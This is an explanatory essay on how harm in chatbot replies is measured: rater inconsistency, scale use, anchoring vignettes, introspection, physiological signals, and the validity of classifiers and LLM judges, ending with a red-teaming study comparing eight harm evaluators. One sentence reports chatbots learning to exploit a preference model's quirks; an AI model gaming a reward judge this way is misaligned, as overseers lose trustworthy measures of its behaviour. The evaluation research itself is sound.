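A judgement constructed on the spot is different, because the person weighs real considerations but has no settled way of combining them. People respond more favourably to a treatment with a "90% survival rate" than to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the odds are the same. Likewise, a rater might call the driving-test remark harmful after noticing the insult to the user's intelligence, and harmless after noticing that it could keep a dangerous driver off the road. Both reactions are sincere, and the verdict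 depends on which consideration came to mind first.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose to tell these cases apart by repeating each question and also rewording it. Someone with a settled opinion should give roughly the same answer every time. Someone who constructs a judgement when asked may change their answer if the new wording draws attention to something else. Someone with no attitude may give scattered answers even to identical questions. The researchers admit that the last two cases can look the same in practice, since a very unstable judgement also produces scattered answers.

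### The same reply, rated twice

In the PRISM dataset, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies for quality, not harm. A search for exact repeats found 44 cases in which one person had given the same reply from the same model, to the same message, scores at least 15 points apart. One participant had scored a polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed judgements. One constructed judgement concerned a noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 one time and 54 another. A reader can reasonably see that answer as balanced or as evasive. Four other cases looked like confusion or careless reading, such as a score of 91 for a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's message. The researchers thought the remaining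 case reflected a real but unsettled opinion.

These proportions can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The overall rate of conflict in PRISM is also unclear. In the researchers' main count, 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical items (20 percent) have conflicting scores. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports conflicting scores in 55 percent of a much larger set of pairs.

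The classification also relies on the researchers' sense of what people could have opinions about. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, mostly because they had decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about them. But someone having a bad day might dislike a chatbot's cheerful "Hi there!"

For harm, Ghafouri and colleagues turned to the PluriHarms ratings. Nobody there rated the same prompt twice, so they looked for pairs of similar prompts and found seven. They judged that three pairs made equivalent requests in different words:

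| Subject of the pair | Average harm ratings of the two wordings | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of bank executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Interfering with a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7 percent). One rater gave one of the two reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

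Averages can hide inconsistency in individual ratings. In the software pair, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, yet the averages are almost identical, so increases and decreases must have nearly cancelled out. In the reactor pair, by contrast, one wording received a clearly higher average. Raters may have reacted to more alarming vocabulary, or noticed a difference in substance that the researchers considered unimportant.

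One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and that decision is disputable. For example, one of the two software requests specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, which a careful rater could take into account. Even when the prompts are equivalent, a 30-point gap might not come from the wording, because the same rater's score might have changed as much on an exact repeat. To separate the effect of wording from raters' inconsistency, researchers would have to give some raters the same prompt twice and others the original and a reworded version, then compare the gaps.

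In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was plainly worse than the other. Raters scored them in the opposite order by more than 15 points in 31 of 392 comparisons (7.9 percent). One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about cruelty to an animal and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. It is hard to think of a moral view that would justify those scores, but a rater who briefly mixed up the ends of the scale could produce them.

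The seven pairs of prompts show that some raters change their scores a great deal between requests that others would treat as the same, but seven pairs are too few to establish how unstable harm ratings are in general. People gave the most stable answers to the harmless questions about bankers, where evaluators least need stable ratings.

### Removing inconsistent raters

An evaluator may want to drop inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters in PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, but the details in their appendix support a smaller figure.

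They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above the middle of the scale. Compared with panels from all 100 raters, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half differed on 11. The 18.6 percent seems to come from adding these together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent. But an evaluator who removes the less consistent half would change only the 17 verdicts, or 11.3 percent.

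Some verdicts would flip even if an evaluator split the raters at random. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which a panel of five can easily reach either verdict. A fairer test would compare the 17 flips with the number that random halves produce.

The measure of inconsistency is also a problem, because it doesn't come from repeated or reworded questions. The researchers used language models to sort prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They then measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by how widely the same person's ratings varied across randomly chosen prompts:

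inconsistency = variance within a theme / expected variance of a random set

A rater who gives similar scores to every prompt about self-harm gets a low figure and counts as consistent. But the prompts in a theme aren't equally dangerous. A question about why people hurt themselves and a request for encouragement to do it could both fall under self-harm. A careful rater should score them far apart, but the measure can count that difference as inconsistency.

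In the researchers' own model, themes account for about half of the variation in the measure (0.036 of a total variance of 0.070) and differences between raters for only 11 percent, as one would expect if the measure partly reflects how varied the prompts in each theme are. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the measure, so a company couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

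Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But strict raters may look more consistent because their higher scores leave them less room to vary near the top of the scale. Suppose two raters see the same differences between three replies, but one scores everything 30 points higher. The lenient rater gives 50, 70 and 90. The strict rater would give 80, 100 and 120, but the scale ends at 100, so the last score becomes 100. The lenient rater's scores now span 40 points and the strict rater's only 20, though neither rater is more consistent. Dividing by each rater's usual variation corrects for this only if the top of the scale compresses all of that rater's scores about equally.

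This matters for safety because dropping the "inconsistent" half would raise the average harm rating by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups. If those raters were answering at random, the new average would be a better estimate. But if they had noticed that some requests about a dangerous subject are harmless, the company would have removed its more discerning raters and trained its chatbot to refuse too much. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering improves models trained on such ratings.

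A rater can be consistent without being accurate. Someone who answers 50 to everything would pass every repeat test, so it is useful that Aroyo and colleagues also checked for raters who never varied their label.

### When the same number means different things

Even if Ana and Ben keep giving the remark scores of 80 and 20, month after month, they may agree about it. Ana might take "harmful" to mean "likely to hurt someone's feelings" while Ben takes it to mean "likely to cause injury", and each could accept the other's score under the other's definition.

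Survey researchers say a question has measurement invariance when it means the same thing to different groups and they use its scale in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate a failure of this with the word "helpful", which one rater may understand as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Repeat tests can't detect this, because each rater may apply their own meaning consistently.

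The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. If Ana and Ben have different values, a developer might let users choose how cautious their chatbot is. If they only read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. Researchers can find out which is the case by interviewing raters about how they understood the question. They can also compare people from two groups who gave similar answers overall and look for items on which the groups still differ, since those items may mean something different to each group.

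Groups can also understand a question in the same way and translate their views into numbers differently. Suppose two groups perceive the same severity v in every reply, but their scores follow different rules:

Group 1: score = 10 + 0.8v

Group 2: score = 30 + 0.5v

For a mild reply with v = 20, Group 1 gives 26 and Group 2 gives 40. For a severe one with v = 80, Group 1 gives 74 and Group 2 gives 70. An evaluator might conclude that Group 2 is more sensitive to mild insults and more tolerant of serious ones, even though the two groups see each reply the same way. Which group has the higher average would depend on how many severe replies the evaluator included.

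There is evidence of something like this in safety ratings. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues studied the scores from 0 to 4 that Rastogi and colleagues had collected for AI-generated images. For each demographic group, they checked whether trained raters, who followed written guidelines, were more likely to have called an image unsafe when members of the group gave it a higher score. If a group uses the scale as the guidelines would suggest, that likelihood should rise with each step from 0 to 4.

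It rose least reliably for groups of Latinx and East Asian raters. Among East Asian raters as a whole, it didn't increase consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Yet these groups separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as others did. A developer could learn something from whether these raters objected to an image, but should be careful about treating a 3 as a stronger objection than a 1.

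The result depends on the standard of comparison. When Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd as the standard instead of the trained raters, groups of Black raters matched it least well, both in how their scores rose and in separating safe from unsafe. These raters may have used the scale well but seen harms that the guidelines covered and the rest of the crowd overlooked. Mishra and colleagues say their statistics can't explain why groups differ and warn against using those statistics to exclude anyone.

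### Fixed cases for everyone

Survey researchers have a method for separating how people see something from how they use a scale. They ask everyone to rate the same few short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, along with whatever the survey is about. An evaluator could do this with three fixed chatbot replies. In the following invented ratings, a third rater, Cara, joins Ana and Ben:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
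|---|---|---|---|
| Curt correction of someone's spelling | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Sarcastic insult | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Threat of violence | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Driving-test remark | 60 | 20 | 50 |

Ana scored the remark 60 and Ben scored it 20, but both ranked it between the curt correction and the sarcastic insult, so they may disagree only about numbers. Cara scored the remark lower than Ana did, yet Cara considers it worse than the insult and Ana doesn't. An evaluator who compared their raw scores would wrongly conclude that Ana judged the remark more harshly than Cara did.

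The political scientist Gary King and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). People in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did. But when the researchers compared each person's answer with their own ratings of fictional citizens, the Mexicans ranked higher.

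The method assumes that people use the scale for the vignettes in the same way as for everything else. This could fail if Ana rates the fixed replies as an impartial judge but thinks of her own failed test when she rates the remark. The method also assumes that everyone perceives the vignettes alike, so that differences in the vignettes' scores come only from how people use the scale.

The second assumption is especially doubtful for offence. Suppose the sarcastic insult mocks an accent that Ana shares. Her 70 may then reflect a stronger reaction than Ben's 30, rather than a habit of choosing high numbers. An evaluator who treats it as a habit and lowers Ana's other scores removes the difference in experience that the ratings were supposed to record.

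Evaluators can partly test the assumption by checking whether raters rank the vignettes in the same order. If some raters think the curt correction is worse than the threat and others don't, they don't all see the vignettes alike. But ranking them in the same order doesn't prove that raters see them alike, since Ana and Ben agree on the order and might still feel very differently about the insult.

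PluriHarms has a simpler safeguard, two example prompts with scores fixed at 0 and 100. The researchers set those scores themselves, so they can't use them to learn how individual raters use the scale. The examples also give little guidance for the middle of the scale, and the researchers aimed to take 84 percent of their prompts from the middle five of their 11 levels of harm.

Vignettes could fill that gap if evaluators chose cases that different groups have no particular reason to see differently, such as bad advice about storing food. But that would make the first assumption harder to defend, because a rater who rarely gives high ratings to advice about spoiled chicken may give them more readily to slurs.

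## Checking reports of experience against bodies and behaviour

Anchoring vignettes only compare ratings with other ratings, so they can't show whether Ana's 70 for the insult that mocks her accent comes from a stronger feeling than Ben's 30. An evaluator would need another kind of evidence, such as whether Ana's palms sweat as she reads the insult or whether she closes the window. How much weight such evidence deserves depends partly on how often people are wrong about their own feelings.

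### Mistakes about causes and mistakes about feelings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often don't know why they judge or act as they do and, when asked, work out a plausible reason much as an onlooker would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. People noticed only 28 percent of the swaps. One participant who had picked a dark-haired woman explained the choice with "because I love blondes".

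Questions such as "Did the chatbot's remark upset you?" ask about a cause as well as a feeling. Nisbett and Wilson think people usually name the right cause if it is obvious and plausible, as when a stranger hits them. An insult is also an obvious and plausible cause, so users may blame it even if something else, such as failing a driving test, upset them more. An evaluator can avoid this problem by randomly giving some users the insulting reply and others a polite one, then asking everyone only how they feel. The difference between the groups' average answers estimates the insult's effect on reported feelings, even if no user could have identified that effect.

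Defenders of first-person reports usually argue that people can be wrong about what causes their feelings and still report their present feelings mostly accurately. Nisbett and Wilson accept much of this. They say that people know their current sensations, and that almost all psychologists and philosophers would agree that people know their own emotions better than observers do.

But some of their evidence isn't about causes. In a 1969 experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, people received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then repeated the task, with more shocks. The researchers gave some of them a good reason for continuing and others a poor one. Those with the poor reason learned faster and had weaker skin responses to the shocks, but they didn't report significantly less pain. The researchers thought these people had justified continuing by deciding that the shocks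 weren't so bad. If that is right, their reports didn't reflect a change in their own pain. But they may have felt just as much pain and sweated less for some other reason.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people make serious mistakes even about their current experience. Most people think they see a wide area of their desk clearly. But if they stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they can't tell a jack from a queen until the card is almost in front of them. Schwitzgebel also describes a time when his wife thought he was angry about having to do the dishes again, and he denied it after sincere reflection. He concludes that she reads his face better than he introspects.

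In *Introspective Insecurity*, Bayne replies that people can pick out a feeling without being able to classify it. Someone may notice an unpleasant state and wish it would stop, yet be unsure whether it is boredom, anxiety or irritation. It may be a mixture that none of these words fits. Bayne also notes that people in the card test correctly report that the card looks unclear. They were wrong about their vision in general, and the test can show this only if their reports during the test are reliable.

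The argument over the dishes is harder to dismiss, since anger isn't a subtle category. But nobody independently checked what Schwitzgebel felt. His face might have shown an anger he wasn't consciously feeling. He raises this possibility himself, though he doubts it explains every such case.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of error by asking simpler questions. Users can answer "How unpleasant was that?" more easily than they can choose between "humiliated" and "irritated". Evaluators can also ask sooner after the experience. Some psychologists give people beepers that sound at unexpected moments during the day and ask what they were experiencing just before the beep.

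In *When are introspective judgments* (2009), Schwitzgebel says that reports of experience are reliable when people can use what they know about the outside world. If a chatbot calls a user dim, the user might say "I feel insulted" mainly because people usually feel insulted in that situation. A rater could make the same inference from the transcript, so the user's answer, even if correct, would add little.

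### What the sensors record

Physiological measures seem to let researchers study experience without relying on people's descriptions of it. To measure skin conductance, researchers pass a tiny current between electrodes, usually on the hand. Sweat makes the skin conduct better, and the sweat glands respond to the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. It partly reflects the balance between the sympathetic system and the parasympathetic system, which calms the body. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp produced by many brain cells. Researchers sort these by frequency into bands such as alpha (8 to 13 cycles a second) and beta (13 to 30).

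All these signals also respond to things that have nothing to do with emotion:

| Signal | What the equipment records | Some other influences |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Sweat on the skin | Heat, movement |
| Heart-rate variability | Changes in the time between heartbeats | Breathing, posture, fitness |
| Pupil size | Widening and narrowing of the pupil | Light, mental effort |
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Blinking, muscle tension, sleepiness |

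Even in a cool, quiet laboratory, skin conductance mainly shows arousal (how worked up someone is) rather than valence (whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant). A user who bursts out laughing at the driving-test remark may sweat as much as one who is humiliated by it. Pupils, too, can widen at exciting pictures as well as frightening ones.

Some researchers look for signs of valence instead. Electrodes on the face can detect the small muscle movements of a frown, and some EEG studies compare alpha waves over the left and right sides of the forehead. But knowing that a feeling is unpleasant doesn't identify it. In *Humiliation as an intense emotional experience* (2014), a brain response called the late positive potential was markedly larger for humiliating scenarios than for ones about anger or happiness, which suggests that humiliation is especially intense. However, the researchers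 knew which scenarios were humiliating from what happened in them, and couldn't have identified humiliation from the size of the brain response alone.

### Sensors and hateful messages

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* reviews 55 studies of how hateful material affects people, most of which use data from individuals, such as self-reports. In *Hate speech analysis as a function of ideology*, Spanish researchers compared self-reports with bodily signals. They showed 39 students, 31 of them women, four 20-second videos of parliamentary speeches, one neutral and one hateful from each of two politicians, the left-wing Pablo Iglesias and the right-wing Santiago Abascal. Sensors recorded skin conductance and heart-rate variability, and after each video the students rated their anger from 1 to 7.

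Progressive students reported little anger at Iglesias (1.59 for the neutral speech and 2.53 for the hateful one) and a lot at Abascal (5.41 and 6.18). Conservatives' averages ranged only from 3.14 to 4.42, with no statistically significant differences between videos. But the researchers say conservatives' bodies responded to Iglesias in a way their anger ratings didn't show. They suggest that social pressure led conservatives to understate their emotion, and they consider the sensors more reliable on sensitive subjects.

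The evidence for this is thin. The researchers present the bodily responses only in graphs, so it is unclear how far they differ from the students' reports, and they write that the two patterns "essentially agree". They don't say how many students were in each group, but if everyone chose whole numbers, the progressives' averages fit a group of 17, and the conservatives' fit a group of 7, 14 or 21. In a group of seven, one student changing an answer from 1 to 7 would raise the average by 0.86 points.

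A more basic problem is that the sensors recorded arousal, whereas the students were asked about anger. A conservative student could have sweated while listening to Iglesias because he was alert or amused, not angry. "Not angry" would then have been a true answer, despite the sensor readings.

The researchers also report weaker bodily responses to the hateful speeches than to the neutral ones, and suggest that students had grown used to hate. Yet elsewhere they describe the opposing politician's hateful speech as especially arousing. The topic could also explain a difference, since there was only one video of each kind per politician, and the neutral speeches were about world politics while the hateful ones were about immigration and party conflict.

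Niebuhr and Neitsch (2022), in *The truth below the surface*, recorded the EEGs of 50 Danes and Germans who read or heard hate speech adapted from real Twitter posts. They used the ratio of beta to alpha waves as a sign of arousal, and the difference in alpha waves between the two sides of the forehead as a sign of valence. Danes reacted more strongly than Germans to swearing and figurative language, and Germans reacted more strongly to references to the Holocaust. Teachers and lawyers had less negative reactions than students, pensioners and church employees. Hearing ironic or indirect posts read aloud weakened reactions so much that the researchers doubted whether listeners still recognized the posts as hate speech.

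The study's abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Fifty people split across two nationalities and five occupations averages five per combination, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the occupational differences. The recordings also can't show why the groups differed. Lawyers might have reacted less because they cared less, or because they were used to reading unpleasant documents calmly.

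In *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes*, Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026) used many more items but even fewer people. They showed 3,984 memes to 16 people in their 20s and 30s, with at least two people seeing each meme. Eight wore eye-tracking glasses, eight wore EEG headsets, and a watch recorded everyone's heart rate. Participants looked at non-sexist memes for an average of 13.7 seconds, directly sexist ones for 15.8 seconds, and memes that portrayed or condemned sexism for 17.6 seconds. The increases over non-sexist memes are fairly small, at about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations.

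Participants looked longest at memes condemning sexism, which would be strange if extra viewing time were a sign of hurt. Those memes may have been harder to understand, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't match the memes for visual or textual complexity. Pupils narrowed slightly at memes that objectified people, which the researchers interpret as aversion. Heart rate didn't differ significantly between types of meme.

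Adding the viewers' eye, heart and brain data to a model that already used each meme's text and image helped it recognize sexism, raising its AUC from 0.768 to 0.794. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random sexist meme higher than a random non-sexist one, and guessing gives 0.5. But the correct answers were the majority verdicts of six other annotators, whose agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.28). Arcos and colleagues therefore found that some people's bodily reactions help predict other people's verdicts. They describe asking viewers about each meme's content but not about their feelings, so the data don't show whether any of the memes distressed the viewers.

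### What people do after an insult

Evaluators can also watch what people do. A user might leave a conversation, block an account, avoid a subject afterwards, or ask a friend or a doctor for help. These actions are often easier to record than sweat, and people who give the same report may act differently.

In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to a recording of a calm heartbeat that they believed was their own. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds weren't their heartbeat, but they didn't report being less afraid of snakes. Their fear may have faded without their realizing it, or they may have been just as afraid but more willing to try. Nisbett and Wilson found correlations between reports and behaviour for five studies of this general type, and all five were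 close to zero.

Leaving a conversation is especially ambiguous because people leave for so many reasons. Suppose 5 percent of replies humiliate the user, 40 percent of humiliated users leave at once, and 20 percent of other users leave at the same point because they have their answer or their bus has arrived. The share of leavers who were humiliated is

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.02 / 0.21 ≈ 0.095

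Knowing that a user left raises the probability that they were humiliated from 5 to 9.5 percent, but more than 90 percent of the people who left had some other reason.

A randomized comparison helps here too, if it includes the right alternatives. In another invented example, 30 percent of users leave after an insulting reply and 20 percent after a polite, helpful one. The insulting reply may also have been unhelpful, so the evaluator tests a third reply that is polite but unhelpful. If 28 percent leave after that one, the lack of help accounts for eight of the ten extra percentage points and the insult for the other two.

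Blocking someone is a more deliberate act, but people also block accounts that bore them. Seeking help can signal serious distress, but people can only do it if they have someone to ask and are willing to ask. In these records, a person too ashamed to tell anyone about a humiliating conversation would look like someone who wasn't bothered by it.

### Getting used to hate speech

People who often see hateful material may stop reacting to it, which psychologists call habituation or desensitization. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) studied this in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, using two national surveys in Poland, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* describes how participants in the first survey said how often they encountered hate speech about Muslims or about gay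 men and lesbians. They then rated the offensiveness of six hostile statements from 1 to 7.

People who encountered hate speech more often tended to be less sensitive to it, and less sensitive people were more prejudiced against its targets. A survey can't establish which came first, because people who don't mind hate speech may spend more time where it is common. The researchers also interpret their laboratory experiment as evidence of desensitization. An experiment is better suited to showing cause and effect, but this one was small.

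Soral and colleagues measured sensitivity by asking how offensive the statements were, so their results bear directly on rater verdicts. Raters who read abuse every day may gradually call less of it offensive. If the whole panel changes together, its members will still agree, and the chatbot will seem to improve. An evaluator could detect this by mixing the same old replies into the panel's work every few months and giving them to a new group of raters each time. If the panel's offensiveness scores for those replies fall while the new groups' scores stay the same, the panel's standard has probably shifted.

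But paid raters may not respond as the Polish public did. Munzert and colleagues expected exposure during a rating task to make people less tolerant of hateful speech, because the task draws attention to what is wrong with it. Clear guidelines could also keep verdicts steady after raters stop reacting emotionally, since a rater can recognize a listed slur without being upset by it. Such verdicts might be more useful to an evaluator than those of a shocked newcomer, but the rater's own reaction would no longer indicate how the slur feels to its target.

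Habituation also matters for the woman who has heard the same slur in online games every night for years and now reports feeling nothing. A defender of the experience view might hope that her body still reacts. PsyPost's *Scientists have found evidence that verbal insults trigger a mini slap* describes a study that recorded the brain activity and skin conductance of 79 women during repeated insults and compliments. The researchers expected some parts of the response to insults to fade quickly and others to last.

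A lasting brain response in the player would show that she still processes the slur differently from other words, but not that she feels distress, and on the experience view only a felt effect counts as harm. Her body may not react much, since studies of desensitization to violence describe weaker heart and skin responses after repeated exposure. Sensor readings would then match her report that the slur does nothing to her, and anyone who still considers it harmful would need a reason other than her current experience.

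### Whether a signal can overrule a report

Researchers treat certain bodily signals as signs of distress largely because they have found them in people who said they were distressed. It therefore seems circular to use such a signal to overrule someone who says they aren't distressed. Niebuhr and Neitsch called their paper *The truth below the surface*, but they justified using EEG partly by noting that earlier recordings had reproduced people's explicit ratings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no widely accepted measure can confirm or override people's reports of their experience. Even for pain, it is far from clear that a physiological marker is more accurate than a report when the two disagree.

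The best answer to the circularity problem is that an instrument can gain trust by generally agreeing with human judgement and then correct that judgement in particular cases. This answer draws on Cronbach and Meehl's example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with touch. If someone takes one hand out of ice water and the other out of hot water and puts both into a lukewarm bowl, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, and people accept that their sense of touch was wrong about the water.

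The same reasoning can apply to distress if evaluators have at least three kinds of evidence. Let a, b and c be the correlations of users' reports, skin conductance and leaving with the distress they actually feel. If the three have unrelated errors, reports and skin conductance should correlate at ab. Suppose that figure is 0.3. Either the reports or the skin conductance could be the poor measure, and nothing in the figure shows which. Leaving supplies two more correlations, ac and bc, and then

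a² = (ab × ac) / bc

Suppose reports correlate at 0.30 with skin conductance and 0.40 with leaving, while skin conductance and leaving correlate at 0.15. Then a² is 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.15 = 0.80, so a, the value for reports, is about 0.89. The same method gives about 0.34 for skin conductance and 0.45 for leaving, so reports are easily the best of the three measures. But if reports correlate at only 0.20 with each of the other two, and those correlate at 0.50 with each other, the value is about 0.28 for reports and 0.71 for each of the others. An evaluator could then have grounds for doubting the reports without assuming from the start that they were worse.

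The calculation depends on the errors being unrelated, and here they may not be. Skin conductance and rates of leaving could both increase when people are excited or angry at something else. Researchers using the formula would then mistake shared arousal for distress. Because the formula captures whatever the measures have in common, researchers would probably have to ask people how they felt to learn whether that is distress.

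The comparison with temperature also has a limit that better data wouldn't remove. A thermometer can correct what someone concludes about the water from their two hands, but the water really does feel warm to the first hand. Physicists could trust instruments over touch because they wanted to know about the water, whereas evaluators studying private experience want to know about the feeling itself. If they trust skin conductance over a user's sincere report of no distress, they may end up measuring bodily stress instead. Bodily stress may be worth measuring for its own sake, and someone could choose to define toxicity by it, but that would be a different standard.

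Outside evidence is stronger when something other than reports connects it to the experience. The encyclopedia describes a 1978 experiment in which people judged whether pairs of letters, such as MO or RP, were in alphabetical order, and then described how they had decided. Those who said the answer came automatically were quick, however far apart the letters were. Those who said they had run through part of the alphabet took longer the more letters they reported. This is good evidence for the reports, because running through more letters should take more time regardless of what people report. As Bayne argues, if a mismatch between report and performance can count against a report, a match should count in its favour.

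There is no comparable rule for how much a humiliated person should sweat, or how soon they should close the window. For now, signals are more useful for deciding which reports to check again. Suppose a user says the driving-test remark was fine, but several measures with different weaknesses all suggest distress, and the user had a reason to seem unbothered, such as a friend watching. The evaluator could ask again in private, and the user might give a different answer, much as Schwitzgebel came to accept that he had been angry about the dishes. If the user still says it was fine, the evaluator has no measurement good enough to prove otherwise.

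## Verdicts given by classifiers and language models

A company testing a chatbot may have far more replies to score than people can read, so it often uses a program to give the verdicts. Nobody then asks the user how the driving-test remark felt, and a human rater may never see it.

### A second substitution

Developers build a classifier from texts that people have labelled, adjusting it until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. They then use it to score new texts. Perspective API, for example, gives each text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to perceive it as toxic. An evaluator picks a cutoff, such as 0.5, and counts every text that scores above it as toxic.

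With an LLM judge, the evaluator instead gives a language model the reply and a written criterion, and the model returns a verdict. Some criteria are a single-line instruction to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. The scoring guide in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is nearly 5,000 words long.

To check either kind of program, evaluators usually have people rate a sample of the same replies and measure how well the two sets of verdicts agree. But if the evaluator wants to know about users' distress, the human verdicts are already a substitute for it, and the program's verdicts are a substitute for the human ones. If the human verdicts match users' distress poorly, close agreement with them doesn't make the program a good measure of distress.

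The mathematics of correlation shows how little the check can settle. Let p be the correlation between the program's scores and the raters' scores, and q the correlation between the raters' scores and users' distress. The correlation between the program's scores and distress can then be anywhere in the range

pq ± √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

If the program's verdicts correlate with the raters' at p = 0.9, and the raters' verdicts correlate with distress at q = 0.4, the program's correlation with distress could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.76. The program might be useless as a guide to distress, or it might be better than the raters, perhaps because learning from many people's labels averages out individual mistakes. Comparing it with the same raters again won't show which of these is true.

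*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* criticizes early research on LLM judges for relying mainly on convergent validity, meaning agreement with human judgements, even though researchers don't agree on how to collect those judgements or what should count as one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues add that high agreement is meaningless if the people had no real opinion about the replies.

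If people answered at random, no program could predict their answers to new items well, so high agreement between a program and the raters shows that the labels contain some pattern. The pattern may have little to do with harm or quality, though. Raters with no opinion might all prefer the longer reply, and a program could learn to do the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods blind to the property being judged could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets.

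Errors like these also affect training when developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards. A chatbot can then learn to exploit any difference the judge fails to detect, much as Bai and colleagues' chatbots learned to exploit the quirks of one preference model.

### Eight evaluators and the same replies

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Another 23 used a definition from earlier work, and 18 left the matter to the program that gave the verdicts. (A few papers did more than one of these.)

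To see how much the choice of program matters, Wan and colleagues gave eight evaluators from these papers the same 1,040 replies to harmful requests, 520 from each of two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One evaluator simply looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any reply without one as harmful. Three were classifiers, and four were different sets of instructions for GPT-4o. The first author also labelled every reply and judged 48 of them harmful. The results for six of the eight evaluators were:

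| Evaluator | Llama 2 replies called harmful | Llama 3 replies called harmful | Kappa with the human | Missed, of the human's 48 | Flagged, but not by the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
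| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The eight evaluators each called between 1.9 and 7.7 percent of a model's replies harmful. All eight agreed that 918 of the 1,040 replies were not successful attacks and that 10 were. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies the human judged to be successful attacks.

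Because most replies were easy, simple agreement is misleading here. OpenAI Moderation, a service for screening text, gave the same verdict as the human on 92 percent of the replies but caught only 13 of the 48 the human judged harmful. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale also flagged 48 replies, but the human had not flagged 16 of them. Its 16 false alarms and 16 misses cancelled out in the total, as the formula for the bias in a harm score allows.

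Two evaluators also disagreed about which model was safer. The HarmBench classifier, which comes from a public safety test, found Llama 3 safer, and OpenAI Moderation found Llama 2 safer. The human labels show little difference between them. (The HarmBench difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.)

The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama 3's replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation received each reply without the request, and it flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human rater had passed. The phrase list identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The word "bomb" in a refusal seems to have been enough for OpenAI Moderation to flag it.

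The measured rate of harmful output also depends on the evaluator's cutoff. The rate was 4.6 percent when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more on a 1–5 scale as harmful, and 1.3 percent when they counted only 5s, as some papers do. Flagging refusals as harmful is plainly a mistake. This counts against the view that a measuring procedure defines the concept it measures, because on that view each program and cutoff would have its own kind of harmfulness, and the flagged refusals would be harmful in one of those senses.

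Automated evaluators may still be reliable for detecting large differences. Results from all eight evaluators showed that one method of bypassing the models' safeguards worked far better than another, though the estimated gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

### Complying with a request and causing harm

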